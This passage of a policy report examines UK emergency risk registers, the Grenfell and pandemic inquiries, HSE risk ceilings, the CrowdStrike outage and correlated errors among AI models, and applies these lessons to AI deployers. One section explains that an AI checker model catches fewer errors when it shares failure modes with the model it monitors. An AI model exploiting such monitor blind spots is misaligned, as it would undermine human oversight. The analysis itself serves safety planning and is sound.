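The UK government (2025) decided to keep lead departments because they have the expertise and contacts needed for planning. But the Cabinet Office now leads jointly with them on risks that would affect the whole country, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. Groups of outside experts challenge the assumptions in the national assessment. The government is also working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to examine how well existing capabilities would cope with a wider range of scenarios.

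The 2022 national assessment also included more generic pandemic scenarios, and planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office. In 2025 the government held the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, and in March 2026 it published a new pandemic strategy.

The main reform is unfinished. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing the method behind the national assessment, including whether to use several scenarios for each risk. It plans to introduce changes from 2027, three years after Hallett's report and 17 years after Hine's warning.

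Hallett also wants governments to give likelihood less weight when they set priorities, as the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended in 2021. Likelihood is hard to estimate, and an unlikely disaster does just as much damage if it happens. But planners with limited money have few ways to choose between many possible disasters, and ignoring likelihood would remove one of them. Hallett's suggestion that planners also work backwards from the capabilities they have seems more useful. Spare hospital capacity would help in many emergencies, so planners wouldn't need to predict which one was coming.

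### The Grenfell Tower fire

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea (RBKC), killed 72 people. Hundreds more had to leave their homes in the tower and nearby buildings.

None of the national, London and borough risk registers covering the area around Grenfell Tower listed a major fire in a tower block. The national register of March 2015 and the London register of February 2017 did list severe wildfires. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's Phase 2 report (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024) examined how the risk of a tower block fire was left out.

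The London group left it out partly because the national register did. The group had also not identified tower block fires as a risk that needed a London-wide approach, although Lakanal House in Southwark had burned in 2009 and Adair Tower, in Kensington and Chelsea itself, had burned in October 2015. The panel found that the two councils should have made sure the London assessors took account of these fires. The London Fire Brigade, which had the main responsibility for identifying fire risks in the city, had not alerted the assessors either. A national database meant to collect lessons from major incidents contained nothing about either fire.

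Hammond could not tell the Inquiry whether the national assessors had considered and rejected the risk of a tower block fire or had never thought of it. A list of excluded risks would have answered that question.

How much the omission mattered is less clear. Hammond argued that responders should have been ready anyway, because other scenarios in the national assessment already required planning for very similar outcomes. This is the argument for planning around common consequences. Moore-Bick and colleagues thought a national entry would have made a London entry significantly more likely, and Hammond accepted that it would have given responders a focus.

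Both points are reasonable, but much of what went wrong after the fire had little to do with the type of emergency. The council had no effective way of recording who was displaced or missing, as the Inquiry noted in a recommendation reproduced in the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). According to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 74*, the council also had far too few people in key emergency roles and nobody in the post responsible for leading humanitarian assistance. It relied on staff with other jobs to volunteer for emergency work, and too few did. In October 2014, a report warned the chief executive of a "significant shortfall" in trained volunteers, and the council's emergency planning manager sent another warning in January 2016.

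A gas explosion or a flood that displaced hundreds of people would have needed the same records and staff. Adding tower block fires to the register would not have given the council more trained staff. The council's failure to act on what it already knew about staffing probably did more harm to survivors in the first few days than its failure to assess the risk of such a fire. Neither failure explains the fire itself. An entry in an emergency register would not have removed the combustible cladding from the tower, and the Civil Contingencies Act would not have required anyone to remove it.

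### Who could make the council do better?

The London Resilience Forum could bring the council to a meeting, but forums have no power to direct their members. Under Part 1 of the Act, ministers can make legally binding orders with Parliament's approval or, in urgent cases, give a responder written directions that last for 21 days. Moore-Bick and colleagues found that ministers used neither power after the fire. London Gold, an arrangement through which the capital's councils support each other in an emergency, took control on the afternoon of 16 June, two days after the fire. Until then the council was in charge, and community and faith groups provided much of the help people needed.

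In BSR Team 1's *Module 4 Opening Submissions*, lawyers for some of the bereaved, survivors and residents argued that when a disaster affects only one place, the Act "gambles" people's recovery on how capable their council happens to be. They were representing one side, but the events of that week support their argument.

Recommendation 42, one of two Inquiry recommendations that bear directly on the problem, asked the UK government to review the Act and consider letting a minister temporarily carry out the functions of a failing Category 1 responder. The government concluded that existing powers could have supported such an intervention and decided not to change them. It will instead write clearer guidance on their use, and has marked the recommendation as complete.

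The government has a point, since ministers who did not use their existing powers in 2017 might not have used a new one. But ordering a council to open a rest centre does little if the council has nobody to run it. The power the Inquiry suggested would have let the minister do the work instead.

Recommendation 47 was for forums to adopt national standards and independent audits. The government accepted it in full but was still implementing it in September 2026. The government's criteria for completing it are new standards, reforms to the forums and a tested system of peer review, but not independent audits. Two peer review pilots had taken place, and a full launch was due later that year. The government had planned to extend a programme of stronger leadership to all 38 forums in England by the end of 2026, but the programme has so far reached only the first five areas. The progress report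 on the recommendation gives two different dates for the new standards, the third quarter of 2026 and the fourth.

Peer review is better than no review. People who run one forum will understand another's plans better than most auditors would. But they may be reluctant to criticise colleagues who could later review them, and they would have no power to make a forum fix the problems they find.

The registers changed faster than the system of supervision. The government added fires in residential buildings to the National Risk Register in September 2017, three months after Grenfell, and by 2019 a high-rise fire was the reasonable worst-case scenario for fire. London has since added its own entry. But by May 2022 the London Resilience Group had not considered why the earlier fires had not prompted one, according to Moore-Bick and colleagues. In Kensington and Chelsea, voluntary and community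 groups now have over 30 emergency rest centres, and senior leaders now receive an annual self-assessment against London's resilience standards, according to RBKC's *Our commitments to the Inquiry*.

### Who checks that the plans are good enough?

The government must review the 2005 Regulations every five years and has used these reviews to examine the Act as well. The review completed in March 2017, three months before the Grenfell fire, found both fit for purpose. The next, the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022), found that the Act was still achieving its objectives and did not need a fundamental overhaul.

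That is only limited reassurance, because the Act's objectives do not include matching plans to risks. They are consistent civil protection across the UK, consistency between the two categories of responder, clearly defined tasks and co-operation, local control over planning, and emergency powers for ministers. A forum could co-operate well, complete every task and still have the wrong plan, as happened nationally with the pandemic. The evidence also came mainly from consultations and workshops, and the Cabinet Office describes most of it as "qualitative and subjective". The National Preparedness Commission, an independent body, published its own review of the Act in the same year and called for more far-reaching reform.

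Capability assessments come closer to a direct test, because they check whether the people, equipment and arrangements a scenario would require are in place. The National Capabilities Assessment compares central government's preparations with the demands of its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 edition covered 23 capabilities and was the first to include a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in other people's plans and assumptions.

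A Local Capabilities Assessment now does similar work for the forums. A pilot in September 2024 covered evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local co-ordination, which are close to the capabilities people needed after Grenfell. Three further rounds in 2025 and 2026 covered floods, excess deaths, telecoms and water supply, among other subjects. The Cabinet Office reports that the results have helped departments find gaps between local and national planning, but it does not say what or where the gaps are, so residents cannot tell whether their area fell short.

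A more basic limit is that a capability assessment can show that a plan is too small for its scenario, but not that the scenario is wrong. Even a perfect assessment of pandemic plans in 2019 would have measured them against influenza. Finding a wrong scenario takes someone who is free to question it. The government's new expert groups may help, and so may the independent panels it is setting up to examine plans for the most serious national emergencies. It piloted the panels in December 2025.

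### The case for the system

Public inquiries follow disasters, so their findings are a biased sample that leaves out emergencies responders handled well, such as floods where everyone was evacuated in time. A fair judgement of the system would compare its failures with all of these successes, but nobody seems to have done so.

The Cabinet Office reports that the government sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a series of storms in January 2026. It also reports that local services quickly organised vaccinations and antibiotics when meningitis B broke out in Kent. These examples show responders working together, but the account comes from the government and doesn't compare what responders did with what their plans required.

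The best argument for the Act is probably the one the Cabinet Office made in 2022, that joint planning would be optional and highly inconsistent without it. That is plausible, although there is no similar country without the Act to compare. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments agreed that the Act was broadly meeting its objectives. Hallett's criticisms don't amount to a case against registers. The Inquiry wants more risk assessment at local level, because local organisations are closer to the people who would be most at risk.

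The Act therefore seems better at getting organisations to plan together than at making sure the plan is right. An AI deployer that wrote its register alone would miss most of the benefit of joint planning.

The next review of the Act is due to report in March 2027. In the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views that ran from July to October 2026, the government describes the legal framework as robust but acknowledges weaknesses in the forums. They are not legal entities, they rely on voluntary co-operation, their funding varies by area, and some members take part much more than others. The government asks what difference a statutory footing would make to the forums. It also asks about the effects of leaving its own national arrangements outside the Act, which places duties on local responders but not on the departments that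 write the national scenarios.

Statutory status alone might change little. A statutory forum that could not direct its members would have been no better able to make Kensington and Chelsea train more staff. Much would depend on whether Parliament also gave the forum, or someone else, the power to inspect a member's plans and require the member to fix them.

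## How can a risk tier hide concentrated harm?

The UK's pandemic planners had the wrong scenario, and Kensington and Chelsea did not act on warnings about its staff. But a tier can mislead even when the scenario is right and the scores are accurate. It reflects how much harm to expect, but not whether that harm would fall on a few people or whether many organisations would fail at once. Cox's critique of matrices concerns errors in combining two scores, whereas these problems arise earlier, when the assessor adds up the harm.

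### One expected harm, spread two ways

Suppose two online health services have a million users each. Service A exposes every user to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm over a year. Service B exposes 2,000 users to a 1-in-2,000 chance and the rest to none, perhaps because its chatbot gives bad advice about a medicine that only those 2,000 people take. Both services should expect one serious harm a year:

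- Service A: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1
- Service B: 2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1

The average risk per user is one in a million for both services, but each exposed user of service B faces 500 times as much risk as a user of service A.

The chance that at least one person is seriously harmed during the year is about 63% for both services, and the chances of two, three or four harms are almost identical too. Even a finer matrix will therefore give both services the same scores, and so the same tier, if it counts only how many people are hurt and how often.

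Ordinary testing would probably miss the difference as well. If service B followed 10,000 randomly chosen users for a year, about 20 of them would be taking the medicine, and the chance of seeing even one serious harm would be about 1%. The chance would be the same for service A. If service B instead followed the 2,000 people who take the medicine, the chance would be 63%, but the service would first need a reason to suspect the medicine.

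### Ceilings on individual risk

If only the total number of injuries counts, it doesn't matter whether they are concentrated among one service's users. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, considers this view in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It calls comparing a precaution's cost with the harm it prevents a "utility-based" criterion, and objects that this sets no upper limit on risk. An "equity-based" criterion starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. In practice, this often means a limit on the risk anyone may be made to bear, whatever the benefits to others.

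HSE uses both. Its tolerability of risk framework has an unacceptable region at the top, where the equity criterion applies. In the tolerable region below it, people put up with a risk for its benefits as long as it is as low as reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region at the bottom, HSE would not usually ask for more precautions, although employers must still take reasonably practicable ones.

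For the risk of death, HSE suggests these boundaries:

| Annual risk of death to one person | What it marks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Ceiling for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Ceiling for members of the public, when others impose the risk on them for society's benefit |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable region, for both |

If the serious harm in the example were death, service A's users would be at the top of the broadly acceptable region. The exposed users of service B would face a risk five times the ceiling for the public. A regulator who applied these figures would probably leave service A alone and make service B change or stop, although a risk matrix puts both services in the same cell.

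A limit on individual risk would miss some disasters, so HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people together. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 50 of the 10,000 people living nearby, with everyone there equally likely to be killed. If the chance of an explosion is 1 in 5,000 a year, each neighbour's annual risk is 1/5,000 × 50/10,000, or one in a million. That risk would be broadly acceptable for each person, but if the explosion were any more likely, the plant would exceed the limit on multiple deaths.

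HSE applies this limit to a whole site, such as all the chemical units one company controls in one place, so the company can't get under the limit by assessing each tank separately. A hundred separate companies that depend on the same AI model have no equivalent of a site.

HSE also tells inspectors of hazardous sites to consider both individual and societal risk when they decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Its guidance on the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, includes both in the gross disproportion test. HSE is moving the 2001 framework to web pages, and said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles.

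HSE calls the ceilings guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks and admits that they "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, the annual risk of death in agriculture, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, far below the ceiling for workers. HSE also reports the argument that equity-based rules can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, which overestimate risks, alarm people and lead to precautions that cost too much. The ceilings cover only death, so someone would have to decide what the ceiling should be for a wrongly refused benefit claim or a false accusation of fraud, and there is no obvious way to derive it from figures for chemical plants.

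A ceiling also works only if the assessor calculates the risk for the right person. HSE gives the example of domestic gas, which killed about 1 in 1,510,000 people a year in Great Britain from 1994/95 to 1998/99, a risk below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. If a tenth of the population had suffered all the deaths, the annual risk in that group would have been 1 in 151,000, well above the broadly acceptable level though still below the ceiling. Despite the low average risk, HSE responded with enforcement and publicity about annual checks.

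### The government's work on vulnerable people

The UK Cabinet Office has developed a Risk Vulnerability Tool, which estimates how many people would be disproportionately affected by some of the risks in the national assessment. The Office for National Statistics helped to build it, according to Government Technology's *New tool to identify vulnerable groups*. The tool produces a map for each risk, using data on age, disability and whether people receive care. Experts on vulnerability reviewed it, and officials tried it during the national pandemic exercise.

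Residents can't use it to check their own area. In *Disaster Relief and Emergencies*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Dan Jarvis (2025) said that ministers and officials in the UK and devolved governments had access, but that the government would not publish the version then in development. It will publish the method once that is final.

In November 2025 the lead departments for each risk also received updated guidance on assessing how crises affect vulnerable people. The Government Office for Science's *Social science for national resilience* (2026) describes what appears to be the same guidance. Planners often start with lists of people known to be vulnerable, such as energy and water companies' registers. Under the guidance, departments should look beyond these lists, because who is vulnerable depends on the emergency. They should also include people harmed by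 the emergency's knock-on effects, such as children whose parents stop receiving welfare payments during a cyber incident.

Some of this advice is old. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat (CCS) had earlier told departments to consider disproportionate effects on vulnerable groups. In instructions that the Covid-19 Inquiry later made public, CCS (2024) suggested starting with the characteristics protected by equality law, and explained that it could not easily prescribe a list because the groups vary by risk. Local forums have had guidance since 2008, which the Cabinet Office has revised as *Identifying and supporting persons who are vulnerable in an emergency* (2025). Hallett still found that most pandemic plans did not define vulnerable groups.

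The newer work improves on earlier work by producing numbers and maps, but it depends on what the government already records about people. The government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025), which covers slow-moving threats, warns of "critical data gaps", particularly for the most vulnerable. A map based on age, disability and care would not find the 2,000 users of service B unless the people who take that medicine were also old, disabled or in care. This matters for AI because systems can fail on groups that nobody had a reason to record, such as people who write in a certain dialect or whose names a database stores in the wrong order.

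The other weakness is that the tier itself stays the same. The UK government bases the national impact score on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, from human welfare to the environment, and none of them measures how evenly the harm falls. That may change, since the Cabinet Office's review of the method is partly meant to build in the guidance on vulnerable people.

### A hundred registers and one model

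Harm can also be concentrated at a point that many organisations share. Suppose a hundred councils each use an AI system to process benefit claims, and each correctly records a 1% chance that the system will fail badly enough to stop payments in the next year. If the councils use separate systems that fail independently, the expected number of councils where payments stop is one. If they all rely on the same model, and only the model can fail, the expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no council is affected and a 1% chance that all hundred are.

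| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no council fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 10 fail | About 1 in 160 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

All hundred registers would be the same in both cases, and all would be correct, since every council does face a 1% chance. A deployer of service B could find the problem by looking harder at its own users, but a council could study its own system for years without learning that 99 others depended on the same model.

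A shared model can make plans for mutual aid inadequate, though it may look better because nothing happens in 99 years out of 100. Suppose the councils have agreed to help each other and can provide ten relief teams between them, each able to run one council's payments by hand. With independent systems, ten teams would almost always be enough. With a shared model, there is a 1% chance each year that 90 councils would have no help, which averages 0.9 uncovered failures a year. This kind of mutual aid depends on the helpers being unaffected. After the Grenfell fire, other London boroughs could support Kensington and Chelsea because they were not dealing with the same emergency.

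Most real cases will be between these extremes, because an organisation's systems can fail through its own mistakes as well as a supplier's.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example involved security software rather than an AI model. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, which watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a routine update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but computers that had already installed it needed repair by hand.

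Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft pointed out that the effects were broad despite this small percentage because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the outage disrupted banks, laboratories and emergency services.

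The best figures are for hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans set up to watch for ransomware attacks. Of 2,232 US hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had detectable disruptions straight after the update. The team examined 1,098 affected services and classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing health records and medical scans and for monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of the hospital outages found by scanning network addresses ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours.

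The team regularly checked the connections through which hospital groups share patient records. An average of six failed per day in the two weeks before the outage, and 128 failed on 19 July. A hospital that estimated its risk from ordinary days would have got its own chance of failure about right, but it would not have known that its neighbours would fail at the same time.

The study covered only organisations that use one brand of health record software. Its scans showed whether systems responded, but not whether patients came to harm. Some hospitals may have had workarounds that the scans could not detect.

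The customers' own safeguards would not necessarily have helped. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), customers could run an older version of the main software, so that others would meet any faults first. But the faulty file was a different kind of update, which went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike had tested this type of update in March, and four earlier ones had worked, but a bug in the program that checked updates let a bad one through. A hospital's computers would still have crashed even if its register had truthfully said "we stay one version behind".

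CrowdStrike's main remedies were to test such updates more thoroughly, release them in stages, and let customers choose when to receive them. Staged release deals directly with common-cause failure, because a faulty update fails for a small group first instead of for everyone at once. Only the supplier could introduce it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reported that about 99% of the affected type of software was back online by 29 July. The UK government drew on the outage when it added an entry for "digital resilience failure" to the 2026 National Risk Register.

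### Do AI deployers depend on the same few models?

Many organisations probably rely on the same few AI models, but there does not seem to be a public count of how many use each one. The nearest British figure is for cloud computing, through which many organisations use AI. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* reports that two companies controlled 70–90% of the UK cloud market in 2023. It also notes that a few technology companies' dominance gives them more money to develop AI models, which "concentrates AI risk".

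When a model gives everyone the same wrong answer, the problem is harder to notice than an outage, and buying from different developers may not prevent it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they agreed 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

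*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Without that adjustment, two models that are each right 95% of the time would look similar because they agree on most questions. With it, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies are now old, but if the trend has continued, newer ones will have even more errors in common.

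A second AI model that checks the first, a safeguard many deployers might be tempted to list, would be less effective if both models tended to fail on the same cases. Suppose the first model is wrong in 5% of cases. If the checker misses a tenth of those errors, 0.5% of all cases go wrong unnoticed. If it misses half of them because it tends to fail on the same cases, 2.5% do, five times as many.

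*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The study suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning methods and designs as possible reasons. These figures need some care because the models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, and because even forecasters who never influenced each other would have correlated errors, since they face the same surprises. For example, two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will be wrong by the same amount, in the same direction, on every toss.

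*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that any conclusion about whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement the researcher decides to expect. Most models will get some questions wrong simply because the questions are hard, and a researcher who doesn't allow for this may mistake those shared errors for excess agreement. A researcher with only a few models to compare might make the opposite mistake, blaming all their shared errors on hard questions and missing a real excess.

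This objection affects which safeguard to choose more than how large the problem is. If five lenders wrongly refuse the same applicant, the applicant has no loan, whether the lenders used similar models or the case was hard to judge. But if the case was hard, switching to a different model won't help, and a person may need to review it.

Shared models can therefore produce the pattern of service B across a whole market. Suppose five employers each use AI to screen job applicants, and each wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, all five will reject one in every 100,000 qualified people who apply to them all. If they use the same model in the same way, all five will reject 10,000 in every 100,000. Each employer's register would show the same 10% error rate in both cases, and these applicants would still receive an average of 0.5 wrongful rejections each.

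*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises 2022 work by Bommasani and colleagues that introduced a way to measure how far systems built on shared components exclude the same people. It also cites Kleinberg and Raghavan, who found in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each employer yet leave society worse off than if they had all used noisier, independent judgements. However, Peng and Garg found in 2024 that shared evaluation can help applicants identify which matches are realistic, although it makes outcomes much less predictable for those at high risk.

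### The case for pooling

A register can become useless if it splits every entry by group and by supplier to reveal concentrated harm. The 2026 National Risk Register covers the whole country with 87 risks and eight linked scenarios. A deployer that divided its users into six age bands, disabled and non-disabled people, ten first languages and 12 regions would have 1,440 groups for a single kind of harm.

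Most of those groups would be too small to give the deployer useful information. With a million users, the average group would have about 694 people. If the risk were equal for everyone, as in service A, and one person came to harm, that person's group would appear to have a risk of about 1 in 694, some 1,440 times the average, purely by chance. The deployer could spend its whole safety budget responding to chance results like this. Splitting can also lower tiers, because each small group has a low expected harm, so a deployer that wanted to look safe might choose to do it. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

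Planning for common consequences gives responders another reason to pool risks. AI deployers have a similar reason, because a single fix to a model can protect every group that uses it.

There is also a good argument for sharing suppliers, since a large developer may test its model far better than any council could test its own. Suppose the shared model had a 0.2% chance of failing each year, compared with 1% for each council's separate system. The expected number of council failures a year would fall from 1 to 0.2. But the shared model would fail in every council at once, so with only ten relief teams, 0.18 of that 0.2 would be failures with no cover, while separate systems would leave almost none uncovered. On these figures the shared model is better unless an uncovered failure does more than about five times as much harm as a covered one, which might well be true if families would go without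 food but might not be if payments were only briefly delayed.

### When splitting an entry is worthwhile

National assessors add a second scenario only if its impacts or the planning it needs are different enough. This is a reasonable guide for deployers too: they could add a separate scenario for an exposed group of users if they can identify the group beforehand and would treat it differently.

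Service B passes this test easily. Suppose a pharmacist could check a user's advice for £5 and always prevent the harm. Checking all million users would cost £5 million and prevent one expected harm. Checking only the 2,000 who take the medicine would prevent the same harm for £10,000. A company might argue that £5 million was grossly disproportionate, but it would have trouble arguing that about £10,000. A single pooled entry would make the sensible precaution look unaffordable. Service A has no such group, so checking any 2,000 of its users would prevent only 0.002 expected harms.

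HSE splits risks in this way when it advises on new housing near major chemical plants, using only a few categories that change the decision instead of one for every kind of resident. It advises against significant developments where the annual risk of death is above 10 in a million, and does not object on safety grounds where it is below 1 in a million. Between those figures, it looks more closely at how many people would live there, how vulnerable they are and how long they would be exposed. It uses somewhat different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes.

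The decision to add a new entry should depend on evidence as well as usefulness. One harm in a group of 694 people is weak evidence, but the case is much stronger if the harm has a plausible cause, such as a medicine missing from the model's training data, or if the pattern recurs in new data. But if the possible harm is death, waiting for a second case would be hard to defend.

Splitting a supplier risk into separate entries is worthwhile if the fallbacks would differ. If a council's own staff had misconfigured its system, it could borrow people from neighbouring councils or ask the developer for help. If the model itself had failed, the neighbours would be busy and the developer would be handling calls from a hundred councils, so the council would need its own staff or a system that did not depend on that model. Two entries would be enough, provided the one about the model named it. A regulator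 could then add up the entries from all the councils that depended on that model, which would be hard if they were labelled only "software failure".

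## Does publishing risk information change what an organisation does?

Even a register that identifies the right group of users and the right shared supplier prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. The people at risk often have no legal power to force action, so publication has to work mainly through informal pressure. Scholars disagree about how often it does.

### Two views of published risk information

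In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen American and international policies that require organisations to publish facts about their products or conduct, for example in nutrition labels or school report cards. They found that these policies often fail because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to its intended readers.

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had earlier set out what has to happen for such a policy to succeed. They call the sequence the action cycle:

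1. A law requires an organisation to disclose something.
2. The organisation publishes new information.
3. Users notice the information and work out what it means for them.
4. Users act differently, for example by buying another make of car.
5. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason for it.
6. The organisation changes its product or conduct.

The cycle can break at any step. If each of the five steps after the law had an independent 80% chance of working, the whole cycle would work only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

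Users tend to act on information only if it is valuable to them, reaches them when and where they make a decision, and is easy to understand. They also need a choice. Fung and colleagues report that labels on hazardous substances in American workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to improve their own. The organisation also has to care how users respond. A polluting company may act to protect its reputation, but not because its neighbours have moved away, since it loses nothing when they do.

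A policy can change behaviour without achieving its purpose. For example, a nutrition label meant to reduce heart disease may lead shoppers to buy biscuits with fewer calories but plenty of saturated fat.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, argue that disclosure is the wrong tool where nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, where the risk is hard to explain, or where no agency has the capacity to supervise. For some hazards, such as mercury in food, they think a ban may be better, because people would respond differently to disclosure and some would remain exposed.

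A more pessimistic view is that organisations write risk documents mainly to protect themselves. Power (2004), in *The Risk Management of Everything*, distinguishes a primary risk, such as a company publishing false accounts, from the secondary risk that its auditor will lose money or reputation over them. Power, a professor of accounting, argued that organisations were putting more and more effort into secondary risks, and predicted that reports by auditors and others would settle into a standard form with "defensive, uninformative wording". University references had already become blander, so employers stopped trusting them and hired consultants to check applicants instead. On this account, nobody in particular is to blame, since each author has good reason to be cautious, so Power expected a change in liability law to make little difference.

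The sociologist Lee Clarke goes further and calls some emergency plans "fantasy documents". *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* describes the oil industry's plans for spills in Alaska, which Clarke began to study after a tanker ran aground there in 1989. The planners assumed that crews would recover 62.5% of a 4,000-barrel spill, skimming 1,000 barrels from the sea and collecting 1,500 from the shore. Clarke would count even 20% as a success, and wrote during the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico that nobody had ever achieved it on open water. The planners had applied assumptions that worked for small spills in fairly sheltered water to large spills, and government officials still approved the plans.

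In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke argues that such plans cannot work but serve as symbols of control for the organisation and the public. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, points out that Clarke never settles whether these documents have no effect or add to the danger by making organisations less watchful. He suspects that they add to it, but notes that Clarke gives examples of realistic plans that made disasters less severe. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, Birkland (2009) extends the idea to reports written after a disaster, which often serve to prove that somebody in authority has done something about it.

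If Fung and colleagues are right, publication should change conduct where readers can compare organisations and penalise bad performance, and should achieve little elsewhere. If Power and Clarke are right, organisations will mostly change the published document, so reported results may improve while the harm stays the same. Each view could be right about different policies. A researcher needs a measure of harm that does not come from the organisation to tell which view is right about a given policy.

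### Who reads a Community Risk Register?

The best evidence on the public comes from the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness*, each with more than 10,000 adult respondents. Neither seems to have included questions about registers, but both included questions about the forums that produce them.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
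| Had not heard of Local Resilience Forums (England and Wales) | 73% | 73% |
| Felt somewhat or very well informed about UK emergency plans | 22% | 23% |
| Had seen or heard advice on preparing in the past year | 19% | 23% |
| Acted on that advice (of those who recalled where they had seen or heard it) | 63% | 56% |
| Felt their household was largely or totally prepared | 13% | 13% |
| Knew of the Emergency Alerts service | 63% | 74% |

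More people saw advice in 2026 than in 2025, but a smaller share of them acted on it. Multiplying the share of adults who saw advice by the share of those who acted on it suggests that about 12% of adults did both in 2025 and about 13% in 2026. In 2026 only 17% of those who had seen advice, or about 4% of all adults, had found any on a council website, and presumably fewer had opened a risk register there.

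Lack of interest doesn't explain this, since in both years 84% of people thought it important that the government share information about its plans for large emergencies. Official assessments also don't seem to have shaped what people expect. The polling company Verian found that only 20% of people thought another major health crisis likely within five years, although the National Risk Register rated one at least as likely as most of the other crises in the poll.

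Emergency alerts do much better, as the action cycle would predict. They reach people's phones at the moment of danger and tell them what to do. In the 2025 survey, 53% of respondents who reported receiving an alert about a real emergency said they had acted on it. The Cabinet Office chose to build the national preparedness campaign it announced in July 2026 around the GOV.UK/Prepare website, which gives practical advice, rather than around the registers.

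These figures need some care because they are self-reported by members of online panels, and because people may fail to prepare for reasons unrelated to information. In 2026, 29% said they lacked the money. More importantly, the surveys cover households, whereas a register for AI would be meant to change the organisation that publishes it.

Publishing a community risk register puts limited pressure on organisations to change. Residents who think the local flood plan is inadequate can complain or vote against the council, but they cannot choose a different fire service. Registers such as London's also omit gaps in capability, so they do not help readers tell whether a plan is inadequate. A published count of trained volunteers might have helped journalists or neighbouring councils notice Kensington and Chelsea's shortage before the Grenfell fire.

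Neighbouring areas also receive copies of the registers, and public inquiries have used old assessments to establish what officials knew. The prospect of an inquiry might make a register's author more careful, but it might also make them vaguer, as Power warned.

### What registers leave out

The Bedfordshire register shows that much of a risk assessment can be left out of the published version. According to Central Bedfordshire Council, the local forum has to assess 79 risks identified by the government, but the council's page outlines only those with the highest likelihood and impact in the county. The page also omits malicious threats, such as terrorism, and other sensitive risks. The forum assesses these too, but they are left out because it believes people could misuse the details.

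A published register can cover malicious attacks without giving away much that an attacker could use, as the National Risk Register does by describing them in general terms. It is still reasonable to worry about publishing these risks, because a precise account of how an attack on a water works or a fuel depot would succeed could help somebody carry it out.

AI deployers would face the same choice about what to publish. A bank that explained which transactions its fraud detector misses would show fraudsters how to evade it. The bank could still publish how many frauds the system missed and how many honest customers it blocked. But a bank with an embarrassing error rate could also claim that the figure was too sensitive to release. Customers couldn't check that claim, so someone outside the bank would need to see the full register.

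### Chemical plants and the COMAH Regulations

British law already works like this for factories and depots that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH) are the closest parallel to a register for AI deployers, because the operators who assess these risks also create them.

The COMAH Regulations have two tiers, and a site's tier depends on how much of each dangerous substance it holds. A site with one type of ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertilisers and explosives, enters the lower tier at 350 tonnes and the upper tier at 2,500. For another type, the thresholds are 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes. Nobody has to estimate a likelihood or choose a scenario, so the operator has much less room to argue than with a risk matrix.

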